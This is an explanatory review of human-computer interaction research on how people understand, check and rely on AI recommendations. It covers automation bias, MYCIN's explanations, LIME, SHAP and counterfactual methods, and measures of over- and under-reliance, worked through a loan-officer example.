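# How people understand, check and contest actions recommended by AI: research in human-computer interaction

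## What problem does this research try to solve?

Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. One branch studies AI recommendations, which are answers, decisions or actions that an AI system proposes and a person can accept, change or reject. Researchers in this branch build interfaces intended to help people understand a recommendation, check it and challenge it if they disagree. They then run experiments to test whether people make better decisions with these interfaces than without them.

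A loan officer opens an application and sees the recommendation "reject", with a line underneath about the applicant's short credit history and high debts. The officer is the decision-maker, the person who receives the recommendation and decides. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision affects, and will probably never see the screen. The line about credit history and debts is an explanation, which in this field means any information offered as a reason for a recommendation, whether or not it reflects how the system reached it. The bank's software could display that line even if the applicant's postcode had influenced the recommendation most. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the system computed.

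The recommendation is right or wrong, and the officer accepts or rejects it, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | The officer accepts "reject" | The officer overrules "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** (the applicant would have defaulted) | The bank avoids a bad loan | Under-reliance: the bank makes a loan that fails |
| **The recommendation is wrong** (the applicant would have repaid) | Over-reliance: a sound applicant goes without a loan | The officer corrects the system's error |

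Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The officer cannot tell whether the recommendation is right when she decides, and the bank may never find out, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases whose answers they already know. In this example, under-reliance hurts the bank, while over-reliance hurts the applicant.

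### Why the goal is neither more trust nor less

Describing the aim as raising or lowering people's trust in AI confuses an attitude, trust, with a behaviour, reliance. In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See reviewed the many definitions then in use and defined trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that something will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and lack of time. An operator who trusts a machine may leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort. The loan officer may accept the software's advice despite distrusting it, because she has forty files to finish by five o'clock.

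An invented example shows the limits of simply raising or lowering the officer's trust in the software. Suppose the software is right about 80 applications in 100, and the officer accepts 90 of its recommendations without being able to tell good from bad. On average, she accepts 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, and overrules 8 right ones and 2 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible decisions, she is correct whenever she overrules a wrong recommendation, so 74 of her decisions are correct. If the bank persuades her to accept everything, she gets 80 right, but she follows all 20 of the software's errors and the bank would do equally well without her. If a warning makes her so suspicious that she accepts only half the recommendations, at random, she gets 50 right on average. To get more than 80 right, she has to know something about which recommendations are wrong.

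Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust when it falls short of them. Wischnewski et al. (2023) similarly describe calibration as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. But calibration alone is a weak standard. If software is right about 80 of every 100 files, an officer who believes this is perfectly calibrated but may still have no idea which 20 to check again. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how far trust attaches to a particular function of the system instead of to the whole.

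Their examples show people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

### MYCIN and the first explanations

The idea that a program should give reasons for its advice is about fifty years old. MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised physicians on infectious diseases and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its builders collected from experts, and each rule had a number for the strength of the evidence.

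During a consultation with MYCIN, the physician could answer the program's questions or type WHY. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce such a session in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper. When asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and the facts it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen. It also prints the rule it is trying to apply, under which an infection *not* caught in hospital is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up one level and shows that the program needs the category to identify the organism. Typing HOW with the number of a listed fact moves down instead, to show how the program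 established that fact. For the stain, the program shows that the physician supplied the fact in answer to question 11.

This worked because MYCIN recorded the consultation as a tree of goals, each linked to the rules it had tried in order to reach that goal. It answered WHY questions by moving up the tree and HOW questions by moving down it. The builders wrote all the rules from a library of 60 basic components, each with a template for turning it into English. The explanation was therefore a translation of the rule the program was actually using, so the question of whether it was faithful to the program's reasoning hardly arose.

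The feature began as a tool for finding bugs. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in a later book on the project, one of the developers added a command that displayed the current rule in program code. The team then realised that an English version of the rule would partly justify the program's question to a physician. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who worked on a similar program at MIT, gave the team a stronger reason: an expert needs to see the steps and facts behind a conclusion to correct them. The team later surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

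The chapter lists five reasons for explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Gorry's reason conflicts with the last of these. A display that helps a physician find a faulty step makes her less likely to accept bad advice, while one that persuades her makes her more likely to accept advice, possibly including bad advice. There was a good reason to want to persuade physicians, since they are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice and must first be convinced of it. But much of the later experimental work tests which of the two effects an explanation has.

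MYCIN's builders knew that its explanations showed which rule the program had applied but not why the rule was medically true. Students, unlike specialists, could not fill in the reason from memory.

### People as monitors of machines

A separate line of work came from factories and cockpits, where automation did the job and people were supposed to catch its failures. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly placed to do this. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who has spent months monitoring may be out of practice when he has to take over, usually because something unusual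 has gone wrong.

Bainbridge's more serious irony applies directly to AI recommendations. Managers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify its work in real time. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why his should override the computer's. Bainbridge concluded that where a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must work by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the step he disputes.

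She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer support made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. This is an early example of a problem that later researchers study, the time and effort a person needs to find out whether a recommendation is right.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three kinds of mistake people make with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the person's role becomes a by-product. They attribute disuse largely to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who forget how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose that one engine check in 1,000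 involves a real fire, and that a detector catches 99% of fires but also goes off in 1% of the checks where there is no fire. It will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. A crew that learns to ignore the detector is responding sensibly to its experience, but will also ignore it when there is a real fire.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own observation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the best-known early test of it, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated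 aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

The simulation contained 100 events. The aid failed to prompt a response to six of them, and for six others it gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Skitka calls missing an unprompted event an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission.

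On average, the students put the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, so an inflated opinion of it does not explain why they relied on it and made errors. Lee and See would describe this gap between attitude and behaviour a few years later. The belief that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map was associated with more errors.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses and those without it gave 83.68, according to the NASA report. The aided students gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was silent or wrong. The published abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that holds only for the events on which the aid failed. The aid was right on 88 events, so the students who had it did almost exactly as well as the aid alone, even though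 they also had working instruments to check it against. Whether that counts as a success depends on how serious the remaining errors are, and in a cockpit some are very serious.

Professional pilots behaved much like the students in the laboratory. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Working with a partner did not obviously help either. In a second experiment in the NASA report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, with different kinds of training, and missed an average of 1.85 of six unprompted events whatever the condition.

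The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would have accepted from a human. People often forgive a program's mistakes less readily than a person's, even when the program makes fewer of them, and the aversion tends to be stronger when the task seems to call for moral judgement or empathy. Other experiments have found people who prefer the algorithm's advice, so neither tendency is a fixed trait. The same loan officer could accept the software's routine refusals without checking them, yet resist its refusal of the one applicant she has met. This makes design difficult, because a warning label that reduces overreliance may well increase algorithm aversion.

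### Opaque models and proposed actions

The WHY command depended on rules that someone had written down, which modern machine-learning systems mostly lack. A neural network turns inputs into an output through a very large number of numerical weights, which a training process has adjusted to fit examples, and a loan officer would learn nothing from reading them. As such models spread into lending, medicine and public administration, people again asked for reasons, and from about 2016 this demand grew into a research field called "explainable AI". Developers had in effect gone against Bainbridge's advice and chosen methods that perform well over methods that a person can follow. Many of them now tried to add the explanation afterwards, with a second procedure that analyses or approximates the model. Such a procedure can be wrong about the model it describes, so fidelity became a problem, which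 it had never been for MYCIN.

The consequences of relying too much or too little on AI have also become more serious. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that automation bias has caused harms ranging from false legal accusations to death.

More recently, AI systems have begun to propose actions as well as predictions. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, files or email, and may stop to request approval for the next step. Approving "send this refund" or "delete these files" is a different job from agreeing that an applicant will probably default. The person has to judge whether the facts are right, whether the action serves the purpose she had in mind, what else it will affect and whether she can undo it. Clicking "allow" also starts the action immediately, whereas a prediction would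 have left her time to decide what to do.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* treats how people adjust their trust in AI agents as a central problem for human-factors research. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* returns to Bainbridge, arguing that office workers who supervise agents now have roughly the same job as her plant operators. The comparison seems fair and uncomfortable. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless steps has had very little practice at recognising a harmful one, and will get even less as the agent improves.

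## What can an interface show about a recommendation?

MYCIN could print its written rules, but a bank's machine-learning model usually has none, so designers must choose what to show next to the word "reject". Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £20,000 and has made three late payments in the past year. The software predicts a 0.70 risk that she will default, and it recommends rejection when the risk is above 0.50. The loan officer's screen could show seven kinds of information about this case (the figures are invented).

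| Kind of information | What the officer sees | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Two bars: debt +0.25, late payments +0.15 | How much did each fact push the predicted risk up or down? |
| Saliency map | A scanned bank statement with the overdraft lines highlighted | Which part of the document affected the output? |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With debts of £12,000, the recommendation would have been 'accept'" | What would have had to be different? |
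| Similar past cases | Three earlier applications side by side with this one | How did applicants like her fare? |
| Rule | "If debts exceed £15,000 and there are two or more late payments, reject" | Under what conditions does the software give this answer? |
| Confidence | "70% confident" | How likely is this recommendation to be right? |
| Past accuracy | "Correct in 83% of test cases" | How often is the software right in general? |

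Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built a loan interface with all of these except the saliency map and tested versions of it with 288 people. Whether such displays improve decisions is a separate question with a large literature. It helps to know first how software produces each display, because this determines what the officer can safely conclude from it.

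### Feature attribution and the Shapley formula

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is one of the best-known attribution methods. It queries the model without access to its internal workings. For the loan application, LIME would create a few thousand variants by changing entries at random, and get the model's predicted risk for each one. It would then fit a simple formula to these predictions, with a starting value and a weight for each input. Variants closer to the real application would count more in the fit. The interface shows the weights as bars. In the paper's medical example, sneezing and headache are green because they support a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue is red because it is evidence against it.

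SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its weights from game theory, where Shapley values are a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the participants and the prediction as the proceeds. The contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

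where *n* is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the predicted risk when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* becomes known as well. The first is the share of all possible orders of revealing the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

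With two inputs, this is easy to do by hand. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.30 with neither input known, 0.50 with debt only, 0.40 with late payments only and 0.70 with both. The inputs can be revealed in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

| Order | Change due to debt | Change due to late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Late payments first | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
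| Average (the Shapley value) | **0.25** | **0.15** |

The starting value and the two contributions add up to the prediction: 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70. Debt alone adds 0.20 and late payments alone add 0.10, but together they add 0.40. The extra 0.10 comes from the combination, perhaps because the model assigns additional risk to heavily indebted people who also pay late. The formula gives half of that extra to each input, so an officer who sees only the bars cannot tell that the combination added anything.

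Lundberg and Lee's main argument for the formula is a uniqueness theorem. They require that the contributions add up to the prediction, that a missing input contributes nothing, and that if the model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its contribution doesn't shrink. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet all three conditions, and LIME with its usual settings fails at least one.

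The theorem determines how to divide the prediction once the values v(S) are fixed, but it does not define what it means for an input to be unknown. Most models cannot run without a value for debt, so SHAP substitutes other applicants' values and averages the results. The 0.30 is therefore the average predicted risk, and the bars explain why this applicant's risk is 0.70 instead. To reduce computation, programs often sample the missing values without regard to the known ones. They may then combine her £20,000 of debt with the credit history of someone who has never borrowed, and use the model's output for this impossible person to calculate her bars.

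Computing Shapley values usually requires some shortcut. The eleven inputs in Cau and Spano's loan data already make 2,048 possible sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows.

For images, the equivalent of these bars is a saliency map. If the bank's software read scanned bank statements, LIME would divide the scan into patches of similar pixels, grey out random combinations of them and record how the output changed. The officer would then see the patches that raised the predicted risk, with the rest greyed out. Other methods calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Both kinds of map show which parts of the image affected the output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a map highlights an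 overdrawn balance printed in red, the model may be responding to the amount or to the colour. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image.

### Why this and not that

When the officer asks why the software rejected the applicant, she usually has an alternative in mind. She may wonder why it didn't accept the applicant, or why it accepted a very similar one an hour earlier. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller (2017; journal version 2019) argues that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He calls the alternative the foil. SHAP's built-in foil is the average applicant, whom the officer probably wasn't thinking about. *Explainable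 AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the same survey, notes that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the answer has to cover only the difference between the two cases and not every cause.

Miller's second claim is that people want selective explanations. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and are used to picking one or two causes from many, with some bias. He adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that they explain things in conversation, taking into account what the listener already believes.

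This research is good evidence about which explanations people will find natural, since it studies how they explain things to each other. It doesn't show that a natural explanation helps anyone notice a wrong recommendation. Selecting only a few factors to show can also hide an important one. An officer will read two bars more willingly than eleven, but the nine left out may include the applicant's postcode.

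### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would flip the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and says it would have accepted them at £45,000. They wanted to let people understand a decision, challenge it or do better next time without having to understand the model. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) observes that counterfactual explanations fit Miller's account closely because they contrast two outcomes.

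To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and varies the application. It looks for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output for the altered application, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the real application x. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

Which change counts as "smallest" depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants and adding up the results. If debts typically vary by £4,000 and incomes by £5,000, a fall in debt from £20,000 to £12,000 counts as 2 and a rise in income from £30,000 to £45,000 counts as 3, so the officer sees the change in debt. This measure also favours changing a few inputs a lot over changing every input a little, which keeps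 the explanation short.

A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. They then searched for the changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. A simple distance measure that ignored the different scales of the inputs gave fractional and negative values for race. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, the same measure gave an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. The counterfactuals for black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, race may still have influenced a decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

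The same kind of search is less useful for image classifiers, because it often finds changes that flip the label but are too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples, and they explain nothing to a viewer. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered case has to be possible as well as close to the original.

A single counterfactual can also be true but useless, for example that the software would have accepted the applicant if she were ten years older. Cau and Spano therefore used a program called DiCE to generate several different counterfactuals, and displayed three with the changed values highlighted. People who saw counterfactuals still rated the explanations as harder to understand than people who saw SHAP bars did. Counterfactuals also describe only what would change the model's output. If the applicant borrows £8,000 from her brother to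 pay off debt, the software will accept her, though she may be no more likely to repay. Counterfactuals may still give her grounds for an appeal.

### Similar cases and rules

To show similar cases, a program measures the distance between the new application and each one in the training data, then displays the nearest. Cau and Spano's interface showed the three nearest, highlighted the values that differed from the new application, and gave the model's prediction for each earlier applicant. The designers could instead have shown whether these people repaid their loans, which would have been evidence about the new applicant. Matching predictions are evidence only that the model treats similar applicants consistently, and it could be wrong about all of them.

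The examples may also misrepresent how the model decides. The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees without searching for the nearest applicants. It may treat two applicants differently even if they are close by the program's measure, because they fall on different sides of a threshold it uses. Some researchers build a second, transparent model that copies the first and does decide by nearest cases, but its examples may mislead where the copy is inaccurate.

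For rules, Cau and Spano used a method called Anchors, which searches for a set of conditions that is enough to produce the model's output almost every time, however the other inputs vary. Their screen showed each condition in a table row, along with the rule's precision and coverage. A precision of 96% would mean that the software recommends rejection for 96% of the applications that meet the conditions. A coverage of 8% would mean that 8% of all applications meet them. Precision measures agreement with the software, not with what borrowers go on to do, though the officer could easily misread it as a success rate.

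The rule about debts over £15,000 looks like one of MYCIN's, but a second program produces it afterwards to summarise a model that may contain no such rule. The rule also gives only sufficient conditions for rejection, so the software may still reject an applicant with debts of £14,000.

Cau and Spano asked participants what was good and bad about the explanations they had seen. Twelve people found the rules useful and easy to understand, but twelve others complained that the rules lacked reasoning. Ten of those who had seen SHAP bars wanted to know why the inputs had those weights. MYCIN's explanations also lacked this kind of reasoning.

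### Confidence and past accuracy

A system's confidence is its estimate of the chance that a particular recommendation is right. The loan model estimates the risk of default at 0.70, so an interface could present "reject" with 70% confidence. The figure is calibrated if recommendations with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In that case, 30 of every 100 applicants rejected with 70% confidence would have repaid their loans.

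Suppose the software marks 100 recommendations as 90% confident and another 100 as 60% confident. If it is calibrated, it is right on 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. An officer who has time to check only one group should check the second, which contains 40 errors, compared with 10 in the first. If the software is instead right on 75 in each group, its overall accuracy is still 75%, but the confidence figures don't help the officer choose which group to check, because both contain 25 errors. In lending, a bank can test calibration only on the loans it grants.

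A number labelled "confidence" isn't always the probability that a recommendation is right. Cau and Spano calculated theirs from a measure of the model's uncertainty, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Their low-confidence cases ranged from 9% to 43%. These can't be calibrated probabilities, because there were only two possible answers, and if one had a 43% chance of being right, the model should have recommended the other. In the eight loan cases of the main session, the model was right in two of the four with high confidence and three of the four with low confidence. The researchers had picked the cases to include many errors, so this doesn't measure the model's overall calibration. But participants still followed the high-confidence recommendations significantly more often, and they had no way to tell from the screen that they shouldn't.

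Past accuracy is the simplest figure to produce. Developers run the model on a set of cases whose answers they know, kept aside for testing, and count how many it gets right. Cau and Spano's model was right on 83% of a test set of about 123 loan applications. With so few cases, chance could move the figure by six or seven percentage points either way. The figure is the same for every applicant, so the officer cannot use it to decide which files to check again.

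A classifier can also be accurate for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues describe one that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on its test data. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of that collection and would probably have failed on posts from other sources. This is a good reason to look at attributions and accuracy together.

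### How an explanation can be wrong about the model

LIME worked in that case because its simple formula matched the classifier closely enough, but it doesn't always. Suppose the loan model's predicted risk climbs steeply as debts rise from £10,000 to £15,000 and stays level above that. The applicant owes £20,000. LIME's result will be that debt makes no difference if it samples only applications with debts close to hers, but that debt matters a great deal if it samples more widely. Each result is accurate for the range it covers, but the officer sees only a single bar and can't tell which range it covers. Wachter and colleagues found that local approximations can give widely different estimates of a variable's importance even when the model has only one variable.

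Random sampling adds further error, because a second run can produce different bars for the same applicant. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a model is strongly curved, there may be no simple formula that represents it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the formula matches the model on the sampled variants and showing users the result.

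Counterfactual explanations are incomplete, but they have the advantage of being easy to verify. The officer can enter debts of £12,000, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes.

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Bayreuth, tested how incorrect explanations affect people. Its 136 participants, 83 of them experts by the study's own test, identified birds in twelve photographs, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with an explanation. For some participants the explanation was a sentence describing the bird, and for others it was three pictures of supposedly similar birds. The researchers balanced the cases so that the AI was right half the time, and the explanation was correct for half of its right answers and half of its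 wrong ones.

The study counted a sentence as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, and the pictures as correct if all three showed that species. This differs from fidelity, because the researchers did not measure what the model had computed. In one case, the AI misidentified a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, and all three pictures showed Tennessee warblers. The study counted that explanation as incorrect, though it may have reflected the model's workings and would have helped an alert viewer notice the mistake.

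The pictures had their clearest effect on experts who had first identified the bird correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the AI. These experts kept their correct answer in only 29% of decisions when the three pictures matched the AI's wrong answer, compared with 57% when the pictures did not match. The mismatch seems to have worked as a warning, while three consistent pictures of the wrong bird made the error look well supported. The sentences had no such effect.

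When the AI was right, non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's answer 26 percentage points less often with incorrect pictures than with correct ones. For sentences, the gap was 3 points. Non-experts' final accuracy was 49% with correct pictures and 37% with incorrect ones, compared with 49% and 43% for sentences. However, in the regression over all participants, the correctness of the pictures and sentences had no significant effect on final accuracy, so the evidence for an effect on what people accepted is stronger than the evidence for an effect on their accuracy.

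For the loan officer, this suggests that making an explanation agree with the recommendation is a doubtful goal. Seeing three similar applicants who were all rejected will reassure her whether or not the software is right. The worry is greater when a language model writes the explanation, because it can produce fluent text to support any recommendation.

### Explanations that people can adjust

If explaining is a kind of conversation, as Miller argues, a fixed display is a poor way to do it. Interactive explanations let the officer ask follow-up questions. She might ask the program for a counterfactual that changes only debts, or move a slider and watch the predicted risk change.

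Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether letting people adjust an explanation helps them understand a model. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues review several of these experiments in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026). In a study of student applications, people who could adjust the explanations understood the algorithm better but took longer. In a study of insurance, interactive explanations made people more satisfied without improving their understanding. Kölmel and colleagues point out that interactive versions often reveal more about the model than static ones, so an improvement could come from the extra information rather than the control.

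Their laboratory experiment tried to separate the two. Sixty-four students of technical subjects spent 30 minutes with a classifier that used abstract inputs labelled A to E, so that nobody could guess the answers from outside knowledge. They could choose among ten cases and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group used fixed settings. For a second group, the program set sliders at random before each request. The sliders controlled how readily each input could change and whether it could change at all. The third group moved the sliders themselves.

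| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of exploration (cases selected plus sets requested) | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Score on questions about the model (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The students with control explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they learned no more and were more frustrated. They also excluded inputs from the search in 33% of their settings, compared with 14% for the random program. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to simplify the task. The group with fixed settings rated its own understanding highest, although it scored no better on the test than the other groups.

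The groups were small, with about 21 students each, and all of them scored high, which left little room for control to help. The random and user-controlled groups were also the most closely matched in the information they saw, since the fixed group never saw counterfactuals with an input shut out. More importantly, the students, unlike people doing real work, had no decision to make. They had to work out how the inputs and the outcome depended on one another, and because the inputs were called A to E, they began with no knowledge of what the inputs meant and no suspicion to test. An officer who suspects that the software penalises certain postcodes, by contrast, could change only the postcode and get an answer in seconds.

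## How is reliance on AI measured?

A test of reliance, unlike Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, gives people a decision to make and a recommendation they can accept or reject. Researchers count these choices in different ways, so the same hundred decisions can produce an over-reliance rate of 84%, 60% or 17%.

### The standard experiment

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical experiment, in which 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Crowd-workers had written the fake ones for an earlier research project, so the right answers were known. Participants practised on two reviews with feedback and then judged 16 more without it. For each review, they gave a first answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and could keep their own or change it. One group saw only the AI's answer,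 while the other also saw LIME highlights on the words that had influenced it. Participants earned 12 cents for each right decision, on top of a fixed payment.

The first answer shows what the person would have decided without the AI. Some experiments skip the first answer and show the recommendation together with the case, as the bank's software does. The researcher then cannot tell whether a correct recommendation changed the participant's mind or only matched what she already thought. But asking for a first answer may itself change behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer may think harder about the case or be reluctant to back down.

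Experimenters also choose how often the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, so a participant would normally have seen about two errors in 16 reviews, too few to show how she handles them. The researchers therefore selected reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half, and Spitzer and colleagues did the same with their bird photographs. This gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but it penalises participants for sensibly relying on an accurate AI. Someone who knew that the classifier was 86% accurate and always followed it would have scored 50%, the same as guessing at random.

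### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person changed to the AI's answer.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

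If a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 40%, sees the software's figure of 70% and settles on 60%, she has moved 20 of the 30 points towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.67. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded.

None of the three measures accounts for whether the advice was correct. An officer who moved two-thirds of the way towards the recommended figure gets a weight of 0.67 whether that figure was right or wrong.

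### Two ratios and a worked example

Suppose the bank tests its loan officer on 100 past applications whose outcomes it knows. She must accept or reject each one. Her first answer is right in 60 cases and the software's recommendation is right in 75 (the figures are invented).

| Before she sees the recommendation | Cases | What she does afterwards | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
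| Only the software is right | 25 | Switches in 15, keeps her answer in 10 | 15 |
| Only the officer is right | 10 | Switches in 6, keeps her answer in 4 | 4 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **69** |

Her final decisions match the software's in 86 cases. She and the software disagreed at first in 35 cases, and she switched to its answer in 21 of them, so her switch rate is 60%.

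Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that account for whether the person or the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the advice when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right, here in 15 of 25 cases, or 0.60. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong, here in 4 of 10 cases, or 0.40. Someone who always chose the right answer in these cases would score 1 on both.

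The ratios leave out the 65 cases in which the officer's first answer matched the software's advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgment. They also see an ethical difference between AI advice that leads someone to abandon a right answer and advice that repeats a mistake she had already made.

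This choice explains much of the disagreement about how to calculate over-reliance. The software was wrong in 25 cases, and the officer ended up with its answer in 21 of them, or 84%. In 15 of those 21, she had already made the mistake before she saw the recommendation. In the other 6, she abandoned a right answer. She had started with the right answer in 10 of the 25 cases, so the rate is 60% if only those cases count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the measures in use, divides the same 6 cases by all 35 initial disagreements, which gives 17%. Over-reliance rates from two experiments may not be comparable if their denominators differ.

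There are good reasons to report the 15 shared mistakes separately instead of dropping them. They don't affect the two ratios, but they matter to the 15 applicants, and the software may have contributed to them. An officer who doubted her first answer might have looked again if the software had not given the same answer.

Measuring only one ratio can also make an explanation look successful when it worsens the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people switched to right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they showed only features, by an estimated 0.3% to 32.9% (99% confidence). But people who saw examples also kept right first answers less often than people who saw no explanation, by 1.0% to 24.6% (95% confidence). Both ranges are very wide.

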